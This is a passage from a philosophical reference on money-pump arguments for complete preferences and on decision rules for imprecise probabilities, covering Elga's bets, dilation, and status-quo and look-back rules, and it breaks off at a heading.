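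A money-pump argument needs further assumptions to connect preferences to losses, and these can be false. Gustafsson lists ten for his argument that preferences must be complete, including Decision-Tree Separability, Rational Decomposition, Future-Choice Independence and the possibility of the Precaution Money Pump. If any of them is false, the argument fails, though its conclusion might still be true.

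Gustafsson's case for the rest of expected utility theory also depends on this argument. His money pump for transitivity assumes completeness, and the one for independence assumes completeness and transitivity. His argument for continuity assumes all three, and he describes it as only almost a money-pump argument. In his 2016 paper, he had already argued that the standard money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. He held that it works if they must be complete but may be indeterminate, meaning that the agent has a full ranking but it is not settled which one.

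Gustafsson argues that gaps are irrational, whereas the AI safety researchers want to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not have them. Whether that prediction is right depends partly on how often a system would face offers like these, how much it would lose, and whether it could avoid the losses more easily by keeping its gaps and changing how it chooses between options it cannot rank.

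## Sure losses and missed gains with imprecise probabilities

A trader can also use bets to pump an agent whose preferences are incomplete because its probabilities are imprecise. Statisticians studied sure losses from betting long before philosophers applied money pumps to incomplete preferences, and they found exact conditions under which an agent's betting prices protect it from sure loss. Those conditions apply to bets that the agent considers together. They don't determine whether the agent is safe when the bets arrive one at a time, or when it learns something between them.

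### One price for every bet

One ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and another pays $100 if it doesn't. An agent names a price for each, and agrees to buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one. It avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $100. If it prices both tickets at $60, a trader can sell it the pair at $59 each. The agent pays $118 and collects $100, so it loses $18 whether or not it rains. If it prices both at $40, the trader can buy the pair from it at $41 each, and the agent again loses $18.

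Bruno de Finetti published the general result in 1937, and Frank Ramsey had reached almost the same conclusions in 1926. De Finetti called an agent's prices coherent if no combination of the bets it accepts loses money in every state of the world. Prices are coherent exactly when they satisfy the axioms of probability, so a price of $60 for the rain ticket amounts to a probability of 60 per cent.

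The theorem assumes what Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, calls two-sided betting. An agent that turns down a bet has to accept the other side on slightly better terms. But someone who cannot tell whether the chance of rain is above or below 60 per cent may not want either side.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

Walley dropped the requirement that an agent take one side or the other of a bet. In his theory, which *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) summarizes, a bet has a lower prevision, the highest price the agent would pay for it, and an upper prevision, the lowest price at which the agent would sell it. If an agent's probability for some claim H ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, it would buy a $100 ticket on H for anything under $10 and sell one for anything over $80. Between those prices it need not trade.

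Write P(f) for the agent's buying price for a bet f. The agent avoids sure loss if, for any bets f₁, …, fₙ and any stakes λ₁, …, λₙ ≥ 0,

sup Σᵢ λᵢ (fᵢ(ω) − P(fᵢ)) ≥ 0,

where the supremum runs over all states ω. However much of each bet the agent buys at its top price, some state lets it break even or come as close to that as one likes.

This demand is weak because, as *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out, an agent can satisfy it while refusing to pay $30 for something certain to return at least $30. Walley therefore added a stronger condition, coherence, which requires that the agent's other acceptable trades never justify a higher buying price for a gamble than the one it named. For instance, an agent that would pay $10 for a ticket on "H and rain" must be willing to pay at least $10 for a ticket on H, which wins whenever the first ticket does.

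Bradley illustrates the difference with Alan Hájek's joking term "Czech book". A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every state, and a Czech book is a set that makes money in every state. Under two-sided betting, an agent that avoids every Dutch book also accepts every Czech book. Under one-sided betting, an agent can avoid every Dutch book and still turn down a Czech book, so Walley's coherence has to require both avoiding the first and accepting the second.

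By the lower envelope theorem, an agent's buying prices are coherent if and only if there is a set of probability functions such that each price is the bet's lowest expected value over that set. The agent avoids sure loss if it never pays more than such prices, a characterization found in *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008). So an agent avoids sure loss exactly when, under at least one probability function, every bet it buys has an expected value at least as high as its price.

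### Why unanimity prevents a sure loss

The protection this gives to an agent with a set of probabilities has a short proof. Suppose that every probability function in a non-empty set finds each of the bets g₁, …, gₙ favourable. Choose any one member π of the set. Expected values add up, so

E_π[g₁ + … + gₙ] = E_π[g₁] + … + E_π[gₙ] > 0.

The bets together have a positive expected value under π, so the agent gains money in at least one state. If the bets together lost money in every state, their expected value would be negative.

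The proof uses a single member of the set under which every bet is favourable, so the set's size and the disagreements within it make no difference. The proof fails when the agent accepts one bet because it is favourable under π₁ and another because it is favourable under π₂, as the permissive rule allows.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues against imprecise probabilities using two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent cares only about money and values each dollar equally. It knows that Bet B will immediately follow Bet A and that it will learn nothing about H in between.

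Let p be the probability of H. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 60 per cent. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 40 per cent. Every agent with a single probability therefore wants at least one of the bets. Elga gives his imprecise agent a range from 10 to 80 per cent, but notes that a similar pair of bets exists for any imprecise probability.

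The table adds Bets C and D, the other sides of Elga's bets. Bet C loses $15 if H is true and wins $10 otherwise, and Bet D wins $10 if H is true and loses $15 otherwise.

| Bets accepted | Result if H | Result if not H | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | −10 | +15 | +12.5 | −5 |
| B | +15 | −10 | −7.5 | +10 |
| A and B | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
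| C | −15 | +10 | +7.5 | −10 |
| D | +10 | −15 | −12.5 | +5 |
| C and D | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Under the permissive rule, the agent may refuse Bet A because it has an expected loss at a probability of 80 per cent, and may then refuse Bet B because it has an expected loss at 10 per cent. The agent then gets nothing, though accepting both bets would have paid $5 in every state. This is the single-sweetening case again, with "no bets" as the starting option and a sure $5 as its sweetening. The agent would accept the two bets as a package, so it misses the gain only because they are offered separately.

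The same freedom lets the agent accept both mirror bets and lose $5 for certain. It may accept Bet C based on the 10 per cent probability and then Bet D based on the 80 per cent probability. An agent with a single probability would never accept both, because it wants Bet C only if p is below 40 per cent and Bet D only if p is above 60 per cent. A status-quo agent refuses all four bets, so it avoids the loss from C and D but misses the gain from A and B.

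### Elga's case against permissive rules

Elga's main premise is that any perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one of Bets A and B. The agent need not accept both, since someone nearly certain of H may expect to do better with Bet B alone. But refusing both bets leaves the agent $5 worse off than accepting both, whatever happens, and the agent can see this in advance. If the premise is true, the permissive rule allows too much, and so does Levi's E-admissibility, which permits the same choices when there are only two options.

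Some of the people who devised these rules knew about the consequence and accepted it. Levi held that an agent need not use the same probability function in two separate decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would bet neither on an event nor against it at odds of 1 to 2. Seidenfeld was "sure that cowards may be rational," though he did not know whether a spread in an agent's odds was cowardice.

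Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise. He asks readers to imagine an agent that refuses both bets and to agree that something has gone wrong. The mirror bets are a harder case for the permissive rule than Elga's own pair, because Seidenfeld's remark excuses an agent that declines to bet, whereas an agent that takes both C and D is not being cautious. A defender of the permissive rule has to excuse that agent too, or add something like the status-quo rule to prevent it from taking both bets.

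### Rules that bet on a single number

An imprecise agent could avoid both problems by choosing one number from its range and using it as the probability for every bet. Under the midpoint rule, an agent with a range of 10 to 80 per cent bets as if the probability of H were 45 per cent. Bets A and B are then worth $3.75 and $1.25, so it accepts both. Bets C and D are worth −$1.25 and −$3.75, so it refuses both.

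Elga objects that such rules defeat the purpose of imprecise probabilities. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The evidence doesn't seem to fix an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Yet if the agent's probability range is 10 to 80 per cent, the midpoint rule requires it to value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45. Elga finds this just as suspect as requiring the agent to be exactly 45 per cent confident.

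Elga claimed that a midpoint agent bets exactly like some agent with precise probabilities. He withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), after the philosopher Sarah Moss produced a counter-example. The rule can go wrong when there are three possibilities. Suppose an agent has no idea whether the next object will be toothpaste, a jellyfish or something else, so its probability for each ranges from 0 to 100 per cent, with a midpoint of 50 per cent. If it prices each ticket separately, it will pay $49 for a $100 ticket on each possibility, spending $147 to collect $100.

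Elga's first objection applies only to rules that tell the agent which number to use. An agent might instead pick a number arbitrarily, without believing that the evidence supports it, and stick to it. Elga discusses a proposal of roughly this kind, in which acting narrows the agent's beliefs. After the agent refuses Bet A, its range shrinks to between 60 and 80 per cent, so it accepts Bet B. Elga objects that someone who puts on a rain poncho would then have to become confident of rain, and someone who puts on a suede jacket confident of a dry day, though neither has learned anything about the weather. This objection does not apply to rules that change only how the agent bets, and not what it believes. Elga rejects those rules too, including ones that judge whole plans or sequences, because refusing Bet B has the same consequences whether or not the agent refused Bet A first.

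### Is refusing both bets irrational?

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, deny Elga's main premise. They hold that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that a decision rule can be legitimate even if it permits the agent to refuse both bets. They also object that if his argument worked, a parallel one would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets.

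This second point will not persuade everyone. Gustafsson argues that rational agents have no preferential gaps of any kind, so he would welcome the parallel argument. But the point shows that Elga's argument has little to do with probability in particular. Anyone who already thinks a lawyer may rationally have no preference between two careers has a reason to doubt Elga's premise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on imprecise probabilities argues that a set of probabilities could still be the right description of what someone believes even if no rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities were satisfactory. Elga's argument doesn't address this possibility directly. He assumes that anyone who allows imprecise beliefs must explain how those beliefs constrain action, and he treats the lack of a good explanation as a reason to reject imprecise beliefs.

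### Gamma-maximin and foresight

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, disputes Elga's claim that no promising imprecise rule can meet his premise. A gamma-maximin agent, which chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value, seems at first to refuse both bets. Taken alone, Bet A has a worst case of −$5 and Bet B has a worst case of −$7.50. But an agent that looks ahead will reason differently:

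1. If it has accepted Bet A, adding Bet B gives it $5 for certain, while keeping Bet A alone has a worst case of −$5. It would accept Bet B.
2. If it has refused Bet A, accepting Bet B has a worst case of −$7.50, while refusing it is worth 0. It would refuse Bet B.
3. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to 0, so it accepts Bet A and then Bet B.

Chandler proves that the result holds for any range. Let a be the lowest probability of H in the set. If a is above 40 per cent, Bet B has a positive expected value under every probability, so an agent that had refused Bet A would accept Bet B. If a is 40 per cent or less, refusing Bet A has a worst case of at most 0. Accepting Bet A has a worst case of at least $5, because the agent can then accept Bet B too, and would refuse it only if refusing had a better worst case. So the agent must accept Bet A.

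Elga already assumed that the agent is certain its opinion about H will not change. The proof also needs the agent to know its own probabilities and to be certain that it will choose rationally at the second bet and remember the first, which Elga didn't state. Chandler thinks Elga gave no reason to accept his original premise rather than this weaker version. The original premise also doesn't follow from the principle that a rational agent never chooses a dominated option. Taking both bets dominates taking neither, but the agent decides on Bet A first and Bet B later, so it never chooses between those two options.

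An agent that follows the permissive rule may refuse both bets even if it anticipates its later choice. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse Bet B, whatever it does about Bet A. At 80 per cent, accepting Bet A is worth $0 on average and refusing it is worth $5. At 10 per cent, accepting it is worth $8.75 and refusing it is worth −$3.75. Since neither option is better at both probabilities, the agent still has a gap between them, so it may refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B. Chandler shows that the permissive rule, which he calls maximality, fails even his weaker premise, as do E-admissibility and a still looser rule called interval dominance.

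Elga accepts the point about gamma-maximin in his *Errata*, where he credits it to Seidenfeld and to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. However, because gamma-maximin makes preferences complete, Chandler's reply protects an agent with imprecise beliefs but not one with preferential gaps.

### Can the agent predict its own bets?

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, accepts Elga's main premise but disputes Chandler's assumption that the agent can predict what it will do about Bet B. In her example, a ticket pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. Almost anyone would pay 1 cent for it, and almost no one would pay 99. At 45 cents, many people would waver, then decide on a whim, and could easily have decided the other way.

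Mahtani compares unstable betting to judging the contents of a large jar of sweets at a glance. People will confidently agree that it holds at least one sweet and confidently deny that it holds a million, but their answer about 150 depends on a coin toss or a passing feeling. She takes such instability to be the typical mark of an imprecise probability. An agent whose bets are unstable cannot work out at the first bet what it will do at the second, so it cannot reason backward from the second bet to the first.

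She concludes that an adequate rule must allow unstable betting in ordinary cases but forbid refusing both of Elga's bets. The permissive rule allows the refusals, while gamma-maximin and the midpoint rule forbid too much unstable betting. Of the proposals Elga considered, only those that evaluate plans or sequences might meet both requirements. She does not endorse Elga's own solution either. People bet unstably all the time, so if precise probabilities require stable betting, nearly everyone is irrational in the ordinary sense of the word.

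How far this defeats Chandler depends on what gamma-maximin is meant to describe. It looks wrong as an account of people who waver over a 45-cent ticket, because they don't calculate worst cases and their choices vary. But an agent could decide to follow gamma-maximin and then do so reliably. Mahtani allows for something similar in a note, where she describes an agent that always accepts bets its evidence does not settle. That agent can predict its own choices even though its evidence leaves the probability open.

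### A pump that works by giving the agent information

Elga's remaining complaint about gamma-maximin is that it sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information. This happens because learning the answer to a question can make an agent's probabilities less precise, whatever the answer is, an effect statisticians call dilation.

Let H be the claim that a fair coin landed heads, so every probability in the agent's set gives it 50 per cent. Let X be some unrelated claim whose probability x ranges from 10 to 90 per cent, and let every member of the set treat H and X as independent. Someone will tell the agent whether H and X agree, meaning that both are true or both are false. Every member gives agreement a probability of

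0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5.

By the usual rule for updating, the probability of H given agreement is 0.5x / 0.5 = x, and the probability of H given disagreement is 1 − x. Both range from 10 to 90 per cent across the set, so either answer will change the agent's confidence in heads from exactly 50 per cent to that whole range.

The effect arises because agreement between H and X is good evidence for heads according to members of the set that give X a high probability, and good evidence for tails according to those that give it a low one. Pedersen and Wheeler point out in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation cannot occur if the agent knows that H is independent of what it will learn. Here H is independent of X, but it is independent of whether H and X agree only for the member that gives X a probability of exactly 50 per cent.

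A trader can use this against a gamma-maximin agent that takes each offer as it comes. The trader first offers, for $49, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. The ticket's expected value is $50 under every probability in the set, so the agent must buy it. The trader then reveals whether H and X agree. The ticket's expected value now ranges from $10 to $90, and the agent goes by the lowest figure, so it must sell when the trader offers $20. The agent loses $29 however the coin landed and whether or not H and X agree.

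Unlike the mirror bets, this pump is forcing. Unanimity gives no protection here because the sale is not favourable under every member of the set. Selling for $20 is favourable under a member that puts X at 10 per cent if H and X agree, and under one that puts X at 90 per cent if they disagree. No single member makes selling favourable in both cases. Gamma-maximin relies on a different member after each answer, much as the permissive agent relies on a different valuation at each trade.

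### What foresight changes

A gamma-maximin agent that looks ahead foresees selling the ticket for $20 after either answer. Buying it for $49 would therefore lose the agent $29, so it declines. It avoids the loss but turns down a purchase that was favourable under all its probabilities.

If the agent already owns the ticket, foresight no longer protects it from a sure loss. Suppose the trader offers to withhold the answer for $29, and will otherwise reveal it and then offer $20 for the ticket. If the agent pays, it keeps a ticket worth $50 and is $29 poorer, for a total of $21. If it doesn't pay, it expects to end up with $20, so it must pay. This leaves it $29 worse off than if it had listened to the answer and refused to sell, which is as sure a loss as any in a money pump.

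Economists disagree about how bad it is to avoid information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, say most economists would consider it absurd or irrational, and count it against theories that permit aversion to unknown probabilities. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that avoiding information results from trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. Someone who knows that an answer would lead them to act badly may have good reason not to hear it. That explains the $29 payment given how the agent will later choose, but not why the agent should choose that way.

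The agent could instead hear the answer and ignore it. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, discuss a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which. Suppose the probability of tuberculosis is one third. A doctor who diagnoses flu regardless of the address is wrong a third of the time. One who updates on the address is left with a probability of tuberculosis ranging from 0 to 100 per cent, and can then minimize the worst-case error only by tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half the time.

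Grünwald and Halpern prove that if an agent knows the overall probability of the event it is betting on, but nothing about how the information bears on that event, ignoring the information gives the best worst case. The trader's ticket is a similar case. Before the answer comes, a policy of always keeping the ticket is worth $50 in the worst case, always selling it is worth $20, and selling it after only one of the answers is worth $15. The agent goes wrong by recalculating the worst case after hearing the answer.

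*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) traces the conflict to two games against an imagined bookie who picks the least favourable probability. The agent should keep the ticket if the bookie has to pick before the answer comes, but selling makes sense if the bookie can pick afterwards. In the example, nothing about X changes when the agent hears the answer, so the first game seems the better model.

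The agent could also remove the conflict by enlarging its set of probabilities at the start. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes how to do this by combining every possible probability of H after one answer with every possible probability of H after the other. Gamma-maximin choices then stay consistent as the agent learns. In the example, the probability of heads in the enlarged set ranges from 10 to 90 per cent before the agent hears anything, so the agent values the ticket at $10 from the start and never buys it for $49. However, the agent no longer treats a coin it knows to be fair as having an even chance of landing heads.

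### What the status-quo rule changes

A status-quo agent buys the ticket for $49, because every probability favours the purchase. After hearing the answer, it would sell only for more than $90, so it refuses $20 and keeps the ticket. It might still lose $49 if the coin landed tails, but that is not a sure loss.

The proof that unanimity prevents sure loss extends to any series of trades like this, as long as the agent updates every probability in its set on everything it learns. Under any member π of the set, each trade the agent makes has a positive expected value, given what the agent knows when it makes the trade. Averaged over everything the agent might learn, the trades together therefore have a non-negative expected value under π at the outset, so they cannot lose money in every state.

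Dilation can still make a status-quo agent miss a sure gain. Suppose a trader offers it one $100 ticket on heads and one on tails, at $45 each. Before it hears the answer, it values each ticket at $50, so it buys both and makes a certain $10. After either answer, it values each ticket at between $10 and $90, so it refuses both. If it looks ahead, it will pay up to $10 to delay hearing the answer until it has bought the tickets.

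## Rules that use the record of past choices

An agent can avoid sure losses without predicting what a trader will offer next. It only needs to know what it holds, or to remember what it has held and turned down. But rules that use only this information never give the agent a reason to make one trade for the sake of a later one.

### Trading only when no valuation objects

The status-quo rule needs the least memory. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a pizza eater who prefers mushroom or pepperoni to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either one alone. The eater won't trade a pizza with one topping for a pizza with the other. Wentworth models the eater as a committee of two, one member caring only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. The committee changes the pizza only if neither member objects.

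Suppose an agent that follows this rule holds H₀, H₁, …, Hₙ in turn. Then every valuation v in its set satisfies

v(H₀) ≤ v(H₁) ≤ … ≤ v(Hₙ).

The agent never ends up worse off on any valuation, whatever the trader offers, in any order. A permissive agent has no such guarantee. If it swaps A = (10, 4) for B = (4, 10) and then stops, it hasn't taken a sure loss, but it is 6 worse off on v₁.

A member of Wentworth's committee approves a change if its own utility does not fall. This is slightly weaker than requiring a gain on every valuation, so the committee would trade (10, 4) for (10, 10), while an agent with the stricter requirement would refuse. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, as long as there are finitely many options. Representing the pizza eater's preferences takes two members, and more complicated preferences may take more.

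The order of the offers affects what the agent ends up with. If the eater starts with plain cheese and the first offer is pepperoni, they take it and later refuse mushroom. If mushroom comes first, they end up with mushroom. Wentworth does not consider this a defect, and compares the agent to a financial market whose traders accept a deal only if none of them loses by it. The market's response to a new deal then depends on how earlier deals distributed wealth among the traders.

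Economists had the rule long before Wentworth. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, credits it to Bewley and Michael Mandler. As Gerasimou states it, an agent that leaves the status quo must choose something that is better than the status quo and not worse than any other available option. The second condition matters when there are several offers at once. Without it, an agent holding A- could choose A from a menu that also contained A+. The agent would gain on both valuations but end up with something strictly worse than A+, which it had just turned down.

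*Non‐Deteriorating Choice* (Bossert and Sprumont 2009) studies a related requirement, which is that some ordering of all the options must rank whatever the agent chooses at least as high as its reference option. The status-quo rule meets this requirement for every valuation in the set. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield suggests that rational agents may regard some options as incommensurate and will reasonably keep the status quo as a rule of thumb. He offers this as an alternative to Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels's claim that "better than" is not transitive.

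The status-quo rule applies only if the agent already has something to keep. Gerasimou illustrates this with a consumer who cannot choose between two insurance policies. If the consumer owns one and keeps it, they are maintaining a status quo, but if they own neither and put off the decision, they stay uninsured, perhaps without having compared being uninsured with either policy. If every valuation ranks both policies above having no insurance, the rule favours buying one but doesn't settle which.

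### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

The status-quo rule also blocks harmless trades. A lawyer who has no preference between law and music, but would like a change, has to remain a lawyer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a more permissive policy, under which an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything strictly worse than it. Swapping A for B counts as turning down A, so the agent may make the swap but must then refuse A-. Since it has no preference between A- and B, refusing A- does not violate its preferences.

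The same look-back rule protects the agent in the Precaution Money Pump, where it holds A and the trader offers A-, A--, B and B- in turn. The agent must refuse the first two because they are worse than A. It may take B, but if it refuses B, it must also refuse B-. It therefore ends with A or B and pays nothing.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent can either take A or move on to a choice between X and Y.

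1. If X and Y were both strictly worse than A, an agent that looked ahead would take A. So if it moves on, at least one of them, say Y, is not strictly worse than A.
2. The policy goes against a preference only if it forbids X, because X is strictly worse than A, while the agent strictly prefers X to Y.
3. In that case the agent strictly prefers A to X and X to Y. By transitivity it strictly prefers A to Y, which contradicts the first step.

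The argument fails without transitivity. An agent might strictly prefer A to X and X to Y but have a preferential gap between A and Y, a pattern that unanimity among valuations rules out. Such an agent might turn down A and take Y. If the trader then offers X for Y, the agent prefers to accept, but the policy forbids X because the agent turned down A, which it prefers to X.

The policy also depends on foresight. If the agent gives up A for a sealed box and then finds that the box holds a choice between A- and A--, it must break the policy whichever it picks. Thornley sets aside losses that result from ignorance. That is reasonable in an argument about whether gaps are irrational, but it doesn't help an agent that wants protection from traders who don't reveal their next offer.

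Gustafsson objects to a similar policy, the Conservative Approach, under which an agent follows the plan it has adopted unless it prefers to deviate. He accepts that this approach never requires an agent to act against a preference, and that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required the approach. But he finds it hard to see what would be irrational about deviating. Suppose an agent in the Precaution Money Pump planned to keep A throughout. Its only reason for not planning to take B- at the end was presumably that it could have B instead. That reason no longer applies at the last offer, because B is no longer available.

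This is a reason not to treat the look-back rule as a requirement of rationality, but it doesn't show that an agent does anything wrong by following the rule. The agent has to choose between A and B- somehow, and a policy that prevents sure losses is a better way to choose than tossing a coin.

Thornley's fuller version, the Caprice Rule, applies to whole sequences of trades. An agent must not choose a sequence if another available one would leave it with something that every valuation ranks at least as high and at least one ranks higher. It may choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. The rule implies the look-back policy, and it also forbids the agent from settling for A when it could go on to get A+. In the single-sweetening case, an agent that knows A+ will follow B must accept B, after which it may keep B or take A+. To follow this part of the rule, the agent has to forecast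 later offers. If it expects further offers but doesn't know what they will be, it can't identify all the sequences open to it.

### A guarantee without a forecast

If an agent can always keep what it holds, the look-back part of the rule needs no forecast at all. The following derivation is this reference's own. Suppose the trader makes one offer at a time, and the agent keeps a record of everything it has held or turned down. It follows two rules:

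1. Refuse an offer if it strictly prefers anything in the record to that offer.
2. Accept any other offer that it strictly prefers to its current holding.

If neither rule applies, the agent may accept or refuse. The claim is that it never strictly prefers anything in its record to what it currently holds.

The proof is by induction on the number of offers. At the start the record contains only the current holding, so the claim is true. Now suppose it is true when the agent holds H and the trader offers X.

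- If the agent accepts X, rule 1 ensures that it does not strictly prefer anything in the record to X. The claim is still true.
- If the agent refuses X, only X joins the record, so the claim could fail only if the agent strictly prefers X to H. Rule 2 would then have made it accept X unless rule 1 forbade this, which means that it strictly prefers some recorded option R to X. By transitivity it strictly prefers R to H, which contradicts the assumption that the claim was true before the offer.

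The second case also shows that rule 1 never blocks a strict improvement on the current holding, so the agent never has to act against a preference, even though it knows nothing about later offers. Rule 2 is also necessary, because an agent that held A and refused A+ would keep something strictly worse than an option it had turned down.

The claim also holds when the trader offers several options at once, as long as the agent never chooses an option when it strictly prefers another one on the menu or in the record. A finite menu that includes the current holding always has at least one option that meets this condition.

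The table follows an agent that starts with A = (10, 4).

| Offer | Better option in the record | What the rules imply | What the agent does | Holding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = (4, 10) | none | free choice | accepts | B |
| A- = (9, 3) | A | must refuse | refuses | B |
| A+ = (11, 5) | none | free choice | refuses | B |
| A = (10, 4) | A+ | must refuse | refuses | B |
| B+ = (5, 11) | none | must accept | accepts | B+ |
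| M = (6, 6) | none | free choice | accepts | M |

After refusing A+, the agent can no longer return to A, even though it started with A and has a preferential gap between A and B. Each refusal can narrow its later choices in this way.

This guarantee is weaker than the status-quo rule's. By the end of the table, the trader has moved the agent to M, which scores 5 less than the best option on each valuation (A+ on v₁ and B+ on v₂). An even lottery between A+ and B+ would be worth (8, 8). The agent has not taken a sure loss, because no single option that it held or turned down beats M on both valuations. Given the same offers, a status-quo agent would have traded A for A+ and refused everything else.

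### Judging bets by the total position

The look-back rule can fail if an agent applies it to one bet at a time. Bets C and D together lose $5 in every state. But Bet D, taken alone, is not strictly worse than Bet C or than having no bets, so an agent that has accepted Bet C could accept Bet D as well.

The agent should instead compare total positions, meaning everything it would be committed to if it accepted the offer. It has a gap between Bet C and no bets, so it may accept Bet C. But it strictly prefers no bets to holding both Bets C and D, so it must then refuse Bet D, though it can keep Bet C.

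The same test protects an agent from a trader who sells it a ticket on heads for $49, makes its probabilities less precise, and then offers to buy the ticket back for $20. Selling would leave the agent strictly worse off than never buying the ticket, so the look-back rule forbids the sale.

The test does not help with Elga's own pair, Bets A and B. The agent may still refuse both, because it has a preference gap between either bet alone and no bets. Its record then contains "no bets", "Bet A alone" and "Bet B alone", and it strictly prefers none of these to what it holds. The record does not include holding both bets, which is worth a certain $5, because the agent never held one bet when it was offered the other.

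A record of past choices protects an agent against sure losses but not against missed sure gains. An agent that trades its way to a sure loss has already held or turned down a better option, so the record includes that option. But an agent that misses a sure gain may have turned down only the first step towards the better option, and it would have to know what came next to see the value of that step.

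Gustafsson argues that missing a sure gain isn't enough to show irrationality, because even an agent with impeccable preferences can be forced to miss one. Suppose a trader offers an agent larger and larger payments in an endless series, but will take everything back and charge a penalty if the agent never stops. Wherever the agent stops, it could have had more by stopping one offer later. This is a weak defence of refusing both of Elga's bets, since there are only two and the agent knows about both in advance.

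### When the record fails

These rules depend on memory. An agent that swaps A for B and then forgets A has no reason to refuse A-. The same can happen in a firm whose employees keep separate records, if one swaps A for B and another then swaps B for A-. The agent can safely forget an option if it strictly prefers another recorded option, because by transitivity anything worse than the forgotten option is also worse than the preferred one. It must remember all the others, and there may be many.

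A trader may also offer an old option under a new description. Suppose a lawyer leaves a job worth (10, 4) to become a musician, and a recruiter later advertises the same job under a new title with slightly lower pay. The job is now worth (9, 3), but if the title misleads the musician into scoring it at (9, 5), neither it nor the old job seems better, and the musician may accept. Comparing new options with the record is therefore only as reliable as the agent's scores.

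The opposite mistake is to treat every change of circumstances as creating a new option, so that nothing in the record can be compared with the present choice. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. By this standard, a new job title does not create a new option. In his example, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only options, because staying at home would then be cowardly. He thinks a person may reasonably care about being a coward, but not merely about which other option was available.

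Gambles that turn out badly raise a different problem. Suppose an agent pays $49 for a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and it lands tails. The agent is now down $49, but this is not a sure loss, because the coin could have landed heads. If someone then offers $1 for the losing ticket as a souvenir, accepting would bring the agent's total to −$48. That is still worse than the 0 in its record, so the look-back rule, applied mechanically, would make the agent refuse a free dollar.

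The agent can fix this by judging the gamble as it stood beforehand. Whenever it learns something, it deletes any recorded option that the news alone has made strictly better than its current holding. Deleting these does not expose it to a sure loss. Before the news, at least one probability function π in its set ranked the holding at least as high as the recorded option R:

E_π[H] − E_π[R] ≥ 0.

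This difference is an average over everything the agent might learn, so it cannot be negative in every case. R therefore stays in the record and keeps protecting the agent after at least one possible piece of news. In the example of the ticket on heads, the agent deletes "no ticket" if the coin lands tails. If the agent only hears the information that makes its probabilities less precise, "no ticket" stays, and the rule still forbids selling for $20.

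No such averaging argument applies when an agent's values change. Someone who always comes to want the career they don't have might pay $1 to move from law to music and then, once they prefer law, pay $1 to move back. Each move is a strict improvement by their values at the time, but together they leave the person in the original job with $2 less. If they keep law in the record, the look-back rule forbids a return that they now strictly prefer. If they delete it because they now prefer it to music, nothing stops them from repeating the cycle.

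Behavioural economists usually explain why people stick with what they have by letting their preferences change with their possessions, which amounts to treating one person as several agents. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this makes it impossible to judge whether someone's decisions leave them better or worse off, and shows that unchanging preferences can explain the same behaviour. The look-back rule depends on stable preferences, because an agent can compare today's offer with something it turned down last year only if the same set of valuations applies to both.

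## Rules that judge whole plans

An agent that knows every offer in advance can work out what a first trade might lead to by listing its complete plans and comparing where they end. It could not learn this from a record of its past choices. In the single-sweetening case, the agent holds A = (10, 4) and can trade A for B = (4, 10), then B for A+ = (11, 5). It can keep A, stop at B or go on to A+. Both valuations rank A+ above A, and there are gaps between B and the other two. If the agent applies the permissive rule to these plans instead of to single trades, it may choose B or A+, but not A. A status-quo agent, which looks at one trade at a time, keeps A.

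Elga's two bets on rain allow four plans. Accepting both pays $5 whether or not it rains, so that plan beats refusing both. No other plan beats another, because which is better depends on which of the agent's probabilities is used. A rule that judges whole plans therefore requires the agent to accept at least one bet, as Elga says it must, but allows it to accept either one or both.

The agent still has to carry out its plan one choice at a time and can reconsider along the way. Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of agent by how they deal with this.

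### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

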